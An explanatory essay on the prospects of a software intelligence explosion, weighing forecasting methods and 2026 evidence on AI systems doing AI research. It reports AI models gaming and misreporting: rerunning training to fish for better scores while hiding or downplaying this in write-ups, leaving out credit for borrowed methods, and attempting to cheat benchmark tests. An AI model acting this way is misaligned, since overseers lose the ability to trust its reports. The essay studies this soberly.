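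Cosmic rays provide part of the test. They have been striking the Earth for billions of years, some with far more energy than the LHC's collisions. If they make charged black holes, those would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is evidence that they are harmless. Danger from neutral black holes is harder to rule out, because one made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider could move slowly enough for the Earth to trap it. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and identified white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars.

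The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow to a dangerous size. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago. In the version with five dimensions, no white dwarf of about the Sun's mass could have survived more than a few thousand years, yet astronomers know of some that are over a billion years old. The two ranges together cover every possible distance, and they overlap between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

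Giddings and Mangano also chose assumptions that would overstate the danger in both calculations. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the stars. Their conclusion holds unless some mistake is large enough to exceed the safety margin these assumptions create.

### Where AI research differs

In both cases, physicists could use well-tested laws to rule out a necessary step with a margin to spare. AI research has no comparable law that fixes how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Researchers have to estimate this from a short and messy history, and the plausible values often fall on both sides of the threshold.

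Worst-case assumptions then stop being informative. If r could be 0.7 or 1.5, someone who assumes the worst will always predict runaway acceleration, and someone who assumes the best will always rule it out. A physicist can say that even the worst case is safe, but the most anyone can honestly offer about AI at present is a range of probabilities.

There are no white dwarfs to look at either, since nobody has observed another civilisation automate its AI research.

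The people who do AI research, and increasingly AI systems, look for ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky points out that a heap of uranium, by contrast, doesn't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod. A company short of chips will look for experiments that need fewer of them. Measurements of a bottleneck today may therefore overstate how much it will limit research later, although some bottlenecks will remain whatever researchers try.

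The feedback loop in AI should take at least months to develop, and people can measure it along the way. Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, shows what measurement can and can't do. The team tracked k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The team kept control rods in place, then withdrew one in small stages. At k = 1.0006 the neutron count doubled every two minutes, and they shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

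The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who watched the instruments without understanding the delay could have added more uranium and had no time to react. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration, not as an argument that AI resembles uranium. But it suggests that monitoring AI progress will be much more useful if researchers also have some idea of where the threshold is and how quickly AI would advance beyond it.

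### The chance that the argument is wrong

Calculations can be wrong even in physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano, in an Oxford talk, spoke of probabilities of less than 10^-40 for a collider disaster.

 As the same 2017 paper points out, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this worry a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

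P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X, given A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the last two gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, so the total risk is about a thousand times the expert's figure.

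Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error somewhere. One safety analysis for an earlier American collider put the yearly risk below two in a billion after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

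The remedy is to have several arguments that don't share the same weakness. Ord and colleagues credit Giddings and Mangano with doing this, since the evidence from stars matters only if the theory of evaporation and the argument about electric charge have both failed. Ord and colleagues still didn't think the safety case for the LHC should be treated as final.

Most estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion are far above one in a billion, and correcting for a possible flaw in the argument changes middling probabilities less. The correction still matters for confident forecasts in either direction. A sceptic's argument might put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If the argument has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, and an explosion would have a 5% chance in that case, the overall probability is about 0.5%, fifty times the sceptic's figure. The same correction applies to a believer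 who calculates 95%. If that argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and an explosion would have a 30% chance in that case, the probability falls to 82%.

Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what probability to give an event if the argument against it fails. A flaw in the sceptic's argument makes an explosion harder to exclude, but it doesn't make one likely.

### Long chains and vivid stories

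The step-by-step method can also produce mistakes. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* takes an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to roughly 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. At 50% for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

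The 2% may have been a reasonable starting estimate. The mistake was keeping 50% for the later stages, because a candidate who survives the first four stages is probably stronger than he had seemed.

The same error can distort a forecast about AI. Six steps that each have a probability of 0.8 give

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

Now suppose that success in the first three would be a sign that the whole process is easier than people thought, and that it raises the other three to 0.95. The result is

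0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.44

Dependence between steps can also bring the answer below 0.26, because the later steps become less likely if early success comes from using up the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky describes two other errors. One is to treat an optional stage as necessary. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth stage never happened. The other error comes from people's reluctance to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a sceptic splits each of the six steps in two and again gives each part 0.8, the total drops from 26% to 7%, although the scenario is the same. To keep the total at 26%, each half would need a probability of about 0.89.

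Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, which goes too far. He criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, who had estimated the odds that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps having happened. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the rates for each stage to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and do much better than by guessing the total. He agreed that it is really hard to imagine several surprises and then update far enough, and he took this as a reason to trust such predictions less, which seems about right. A forecaster whose estimates are badly conditioned should improve the conditioning and keep the steps written down, because the forecast relies on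 them either way.

Listing alternative routes can create the opposite error, as the title *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If six independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. But if all six depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be little more than 10%.

Vivid stories mislead people in another way. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. But Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the combination to be more likely, an error they call the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, a group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by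 a suspension of relations, and gave a higher figure. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, so the longer story was easier to believe. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* concludes that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable.

In one intelligence-explosion scenario that Yudkowsky sketches, an AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals computing power, works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories. He warns that such stories add many assumptions. The story helps readers picture what rapid self-improvement might involve, but each added detail can only lower its probability. The claim that AI research accelerates tenfold by some route is more likely than any one story about how it happens.

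### From Yudkowsky's proposal to Chan and colleagues

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is an early attempt to turn the dispute over Good's argument into a research programme. He thought the main question was how much extra thinking power a mind gains by reinvesting its thinking in improving itself. He set out three broad answers. In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work and progress soon peters out. In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. In the "explosion", an AI improves itself on short timescales without waiting for new factories.

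People had argued about these possibilities for years using brain evolution, chess programs and the history of computer chips. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write its view as growth curves from which predictions could be calculated, and to say which curves the historical record had ruled out. Researchers could then compare the views in a common model, assign probabilities and see how much the answers changed when they altered an assumption. He expected this to settle a few yes-or-no questions at most.

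He already believed the answer was an explosion, and admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model disagreed, he would probably expect to find a problem in the model. This is a good reason to have people with different expectations do the work, and to write down which observations would refute the scenario before the results come in.

In 2026, Chan and colleagues carried out part of this programme. They weighed the possible obstacles to the software feedback loop one at a time, using evidence from AI systems that do real research work.

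| Possible obstacle | How Chan and colleagues read the evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would not prevent an explosion, on limited data and simplified models | A reliable value of r |
| Compute | Mixed | Whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs |
| Data | Depends heavily on the field | How widely AI can learn from its own attempts, as it does in mathematics and coding |
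| Hard-to-automate tasks | Need not prevent one if automation advances quickly enough | Which tasks will resist automation, and how much they will hold back the rest |
| Slow processes | No direct evidence | How far developers can get round long training runs |

Overall, they conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. They add that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close.

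Finding a coherent pathway to an intelligence explosion shows only that no known obstacle clearly blocks it. That is enough to answer someone who calls the scenario impossible, but it doesn't establish that an explosion is likely. Chan and colleagues don't estimate the probability of the whole chain of steps.

They are most exact about compute. They accept, on the limited data available, that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Hard-to-automate tasks have no comparable refuting condition, because nobody has yet said how many such tasks, or how slow, would be enough to stop the acceleration. Much of the missing information is inside AI companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report it, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and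 running AI systems.

Considering the obstacles one at a time also has a drawback, because they affect each other. The existing estimates of r come from years when the supply of chips grew very fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to better methods may have depended on those extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, which is the condition under which a software intelligence explosion would have to happen.

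## Whether AI systems can do the work of AI research

The first step towards an intelligence explosion requires AI systems that can do all the work of an AI researcher, or so nearly all of it that people no longer limit how fast the research goes. A researcher at an AI company might spend a month on one idea. She chooses a question, such as whether a model learns faster from its own past mistakes, then designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips, finds out why it crashed and decides what the results mean.

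The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected AI to take over the engineering sooner than the generation of ideas. Two years later, this has roughly happened.

### The tasks of AI research

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as monitoring a training run for problems. It rates each task from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person leads most of the work. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, and a list based on how people work may include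 tasks that AI systems doing research can skip, such as writing memos to each other.

The ability to choose a research question is especially hard to test because there is no answer key. METR tried in November 2026 by asking models to design new AI evaluations and having its own researchers score the designs (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

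Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. But ranking ideas that someone else has proposed is probably easier than coming up with a good one. Solving a famous problem doesn't settle whether AI systems can do research either, since someone else has already posed the problem. In November 2026, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, after an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab". METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that such a prompt can hide human expertise in choosing problems, training the model and verifying solutions.

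*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the evidence on the remaining tasks. The researchers gave two whole research projects to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. The evidence from 2026 supports roughly the following levels on Epoch AI's scale, though these are not Epoch AI's own ratings.

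| Task | Approximate level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 1 to 2 | METR's researchers found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
| Designing experiments | 2 to 3 | The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed hypotheses much like the experts' own, then tried them out on small or artificial datasets |
| Writing code | 4 | AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, as Chan and colleagues report |
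| Running experiments | 4 | The same agents ran hundreds of experiments without help |
| Debugging | 3 to 4 | The agents fixed nearly every technical fault, but GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people solve in hours or days |
| Interpreting results | 2 | The agents drew sweeping conclusions from a few failed tests |

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of progress on these tasks. It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It has the AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

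P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. If β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of success on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on one four times as long.

A one-week horizon refers to tasks that would take a person a week. The system itself usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

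Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for a 2024 model, 6 hours for a 2025 model and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By then METR was running out of sufficiently long tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests.

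The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40.

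If this pace continued from a 40-hour horizon, AI systems would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, around the end of 2027. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

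A doubling of AI time horizons doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. The rise in time horizons from 4 to 40 minutes between 2023 and 2024 therefore probably took much less improvement than the proportionally similar rise from 40 minutes to 6 hours a year later.

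METR's results are limited by the kind of task it can measure. Most of its standard tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than someone who knows the project could do. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Epoch AI points out that these tasks leave out work like coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success.

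### What AI companies report

AI companies can measure how much of their own research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

That corresponds roughly to level 4 or above on Epoch AI's scale. In the other 74% of the work, AI may still do most of a task under closer direction. Anthropic also wouldn't necessarily be able to do without 26% of its researchers, because they still set the goals and check the output. The share also depends on how a company divides up and weights its work. If every task counts equally, a thousand small code fixes outweigh the decision about what kind of model to build next. Weighting by hours has a similar problem, since an important decision may take only an afternoon.

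The rise is still striking. An S-shaped curve through the two figures would reach about 92% in January 2027. But two points can't show whether the remaining work resembles the work AI has already taken over, and people probably handed over the easiest tasks first.

According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research and development tasks that would take its staff days. In July, the company said GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. It also reports that AI-generated text per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this measures use rather than results.

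The most surprising company claim is Anthropic's statement in June, reported by The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That would put AI close to level 5 on judgement, one of the tasks where it is weakest according to other evidence. Both can be true if most of these decisions are small, such as which setting to try next, and people still make the few that determine whether a project is worth doing.

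Company data can also make AI look less capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR horizons. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that OpenAI's internal horizon lagged the benchmark-based estimate by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, which would mean the lag is growing.

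This is compatible with OpenAI's account from September, because a company that gives AI thousands of tasks can routinely see it succeed at days-long work even if most attempts at that length fail. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems they describe, so independent tests deserve more weight than their size might suggest.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, run by Epoch AI. Owen and Bye looked for a recent discovery that the AI models couldn't have learned about in training, and chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up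 with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that a model's own method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15%. Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared methods after similar training times and left out gains that came from rerunning experiments, Sol's share fell to 15%. This remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's share was 2%, and Owen and Bye conclude that its method failed to improve performance.

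Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own reruns at all. A company that used such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up the researchers' time that the agents were supposed to save.

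Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test could only measure whether they could implement the method, not whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Implementing the idea was therefore difficult too.

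This is one discovery in one area of AI research, and the comparison is demanding because SDPO worked and most research ideas don't. A competent human team with the same 3,000 hours of chip time might also have failed to find anything as good. The experiment included no human teams, so we can't tell how far below them the models were. Owen and Bye also think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

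### Answering open-ended research questions

Another approach is to let AI write a research paper and see whether experts accept it. An AI pipeline has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

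Kirgis and colleagues therefore used better-informed reviewers. They took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had not yet published, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data fed to a certain type of model has changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run AI models, additional money for chips and full internet access, but the answer was not yet online. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

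They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They reviewed the literature, rented chips, repaired crashing machines, ran the experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault a human had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

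The agents failed because they chose badly and didn't reconsider. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, usually after experiments too small to settle the matter. The agent on the persona project planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the human reviewers called a "proof by example" fallacy. Six days is much less than the months the original researchers spent, but both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

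The agents could recognise some of these problems. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments.

This part of the result could be encouraging for automating AI research. If AI reviewers can distinguish good research from bad, developers could use their judgements to train AI systems to do better research, much as they now use automatic tests to train them to write better code. But both papers were poor, so the result doesn't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

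Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the weakness wasn't limited to one model. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence how they do the research. They recruited collaborators with different expectations and want the core team of future tests to include people who disagree with them.

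Newer models have not closed the gap on a broader set of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

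### What would count as passing this step

AI systems would count as able to do AI research if researchers could give them a goal as broad as "make post-training more efficient" and use their results about as often as a good colleague's, without checking them more. A convincing test might repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues on fifty unpublished questions. It would include human teams with the same budget, hide from reviewers which papers came from AI, and check the claims in every paper against the experiment records. No AI system has passed a test like this.

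A rising average share of automated work does not show that AI can complete a research project, because the same average can describe very different situations. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks and AI completes 95% of them on average. If AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others, it finishes the whole project about 36% of the time (0.95^20). With three attempts, it has about a 74% chance of finishing at least once, so a company that can recognise a successful attempt has nearly automated the project. But if AI always succeeds at 19 tasks and always fails at the twentieth, it never finishes the project by itself, however many times it tries.

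The evidence from 2026 seems to fit the second case better. Coding, running and debugging experiments make up much of the work, and AI does most of this well. But if AI asks an uninteresting question or misinterprets the results, even good code has little value.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to bring quick progress wherever success is easy to check, such as in making existing systems faster and cheaper to run, but they don't expect this to produce explosive progress. They also suspect removing one bottleneck will reveal others. For example, few people realised how important energy supplies would be for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

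Believers in the feedback loop can make a strong case that cheaper AI is what the loop needs first, since it supplies more AI labour from the same chips without anyone having to solve an open-ended problem. But the extra copies have the same poor judgement as the originals, so a company would still rely on people to decide what the copies should work on.

For now, human researchers can supply the judgement that AI systems lack. AI can therefore speed up AI research well before it can do all of the work itself. How much faster the research goes depends on how often it has to wait for a human decision.

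## Whether speeding up tasks speeds up research as a whole

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, discussing results and checking her colleagues' work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that used to take her 100 hours now takes 55, with 5 hours for the code and 50 for the other work. Overall, she is about 1.8 times as fast.

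### Amdahl's law

Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the tasks AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds them up. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the rest takes p / s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a calculation they can share. As s grows, p / s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p). The researcher who spends half her time coding can therefore never work more than twice as fast, even if writing the code takes no time.

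| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

A one-off jump that fits years of progress into months requires research to go roughly ten times as fast. By this formula, AI would have to take over more than 90% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it. The share of code that AI writes can overstate its share of the work. If coding took half of the researchers' time, an AI system that writes 80% of the code has taken over about 40% of the work.

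### Why the ceiling can rise

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. That is reasonable for a fixed calculation on a computer, but researchers can change how they work. It made sense to spend a week choosing which of five experiments to run when code took a long time to write, but once code can be written quickly, a researcher may as well write it for all five, provided she has the chips to run them.

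The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another in this way. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula in which β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding and U is the speed-up in the researcher's work as a whole:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, no task can replace another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now ten times faster, U is 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.3 at σ = 0.5, 3.2 at σ = 1 (where the formula becomes U = g^β) and 5.5 at σ = 2. This tenfold speed-up in coding could therefore make her anywhere from about two to more than five times as fast, depending on how far code can replace the rest of her work. Whenever σ is below 1, the overall speed-up still has a ceiling, though it may be higher than Amdahl's.

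The other reply to Amdahl's law is that the remaining tasks may be automated next. Once coding is ten times faster, the other half of the work takes up 91% of the researcher's time, so speeding it up becomes far more valuable. Doubling the speed of that half would raise her overall speed-up from 1.8 times to 3.3 times.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. But the company already has Claude do some of the reviewing, and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire good research judgement, as it has other skills it once lacked. That may be right, though AI systems did worst on judgement in the tests of whole research projects.

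How far either reply holds is an empirical question, and most of the evidence so far comes from software development.

### METR's trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

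Screen recordings help explain why the AI tool slowed the developers down. They spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that when an AI agent attempted some of the same tasks alone, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

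This result is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations behind current models. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to tell how long each task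 had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### A company that doubled its output

A study of a whole company avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

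The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The changes also got larger, and few were later reversed. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they adopted it with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models, so the true factor is between about 1.5 and 2.1.

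Gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although this may be because productive people use AI more. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. That fits METR's early result, since the developers in that study worked on old and complicated projects.

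Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer faced twice as many. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Someone who expects bottlenecks to give way can point out that this one did, within months. But the company may have removed a check rather than sped it up. The share of reversed changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a count of reversals would miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands any more. AI developers may be making the same trade. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)

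An analysis of public code from 224 organisations with AI projects reports that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

### From lines of code to finished software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each stage leading to finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

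| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

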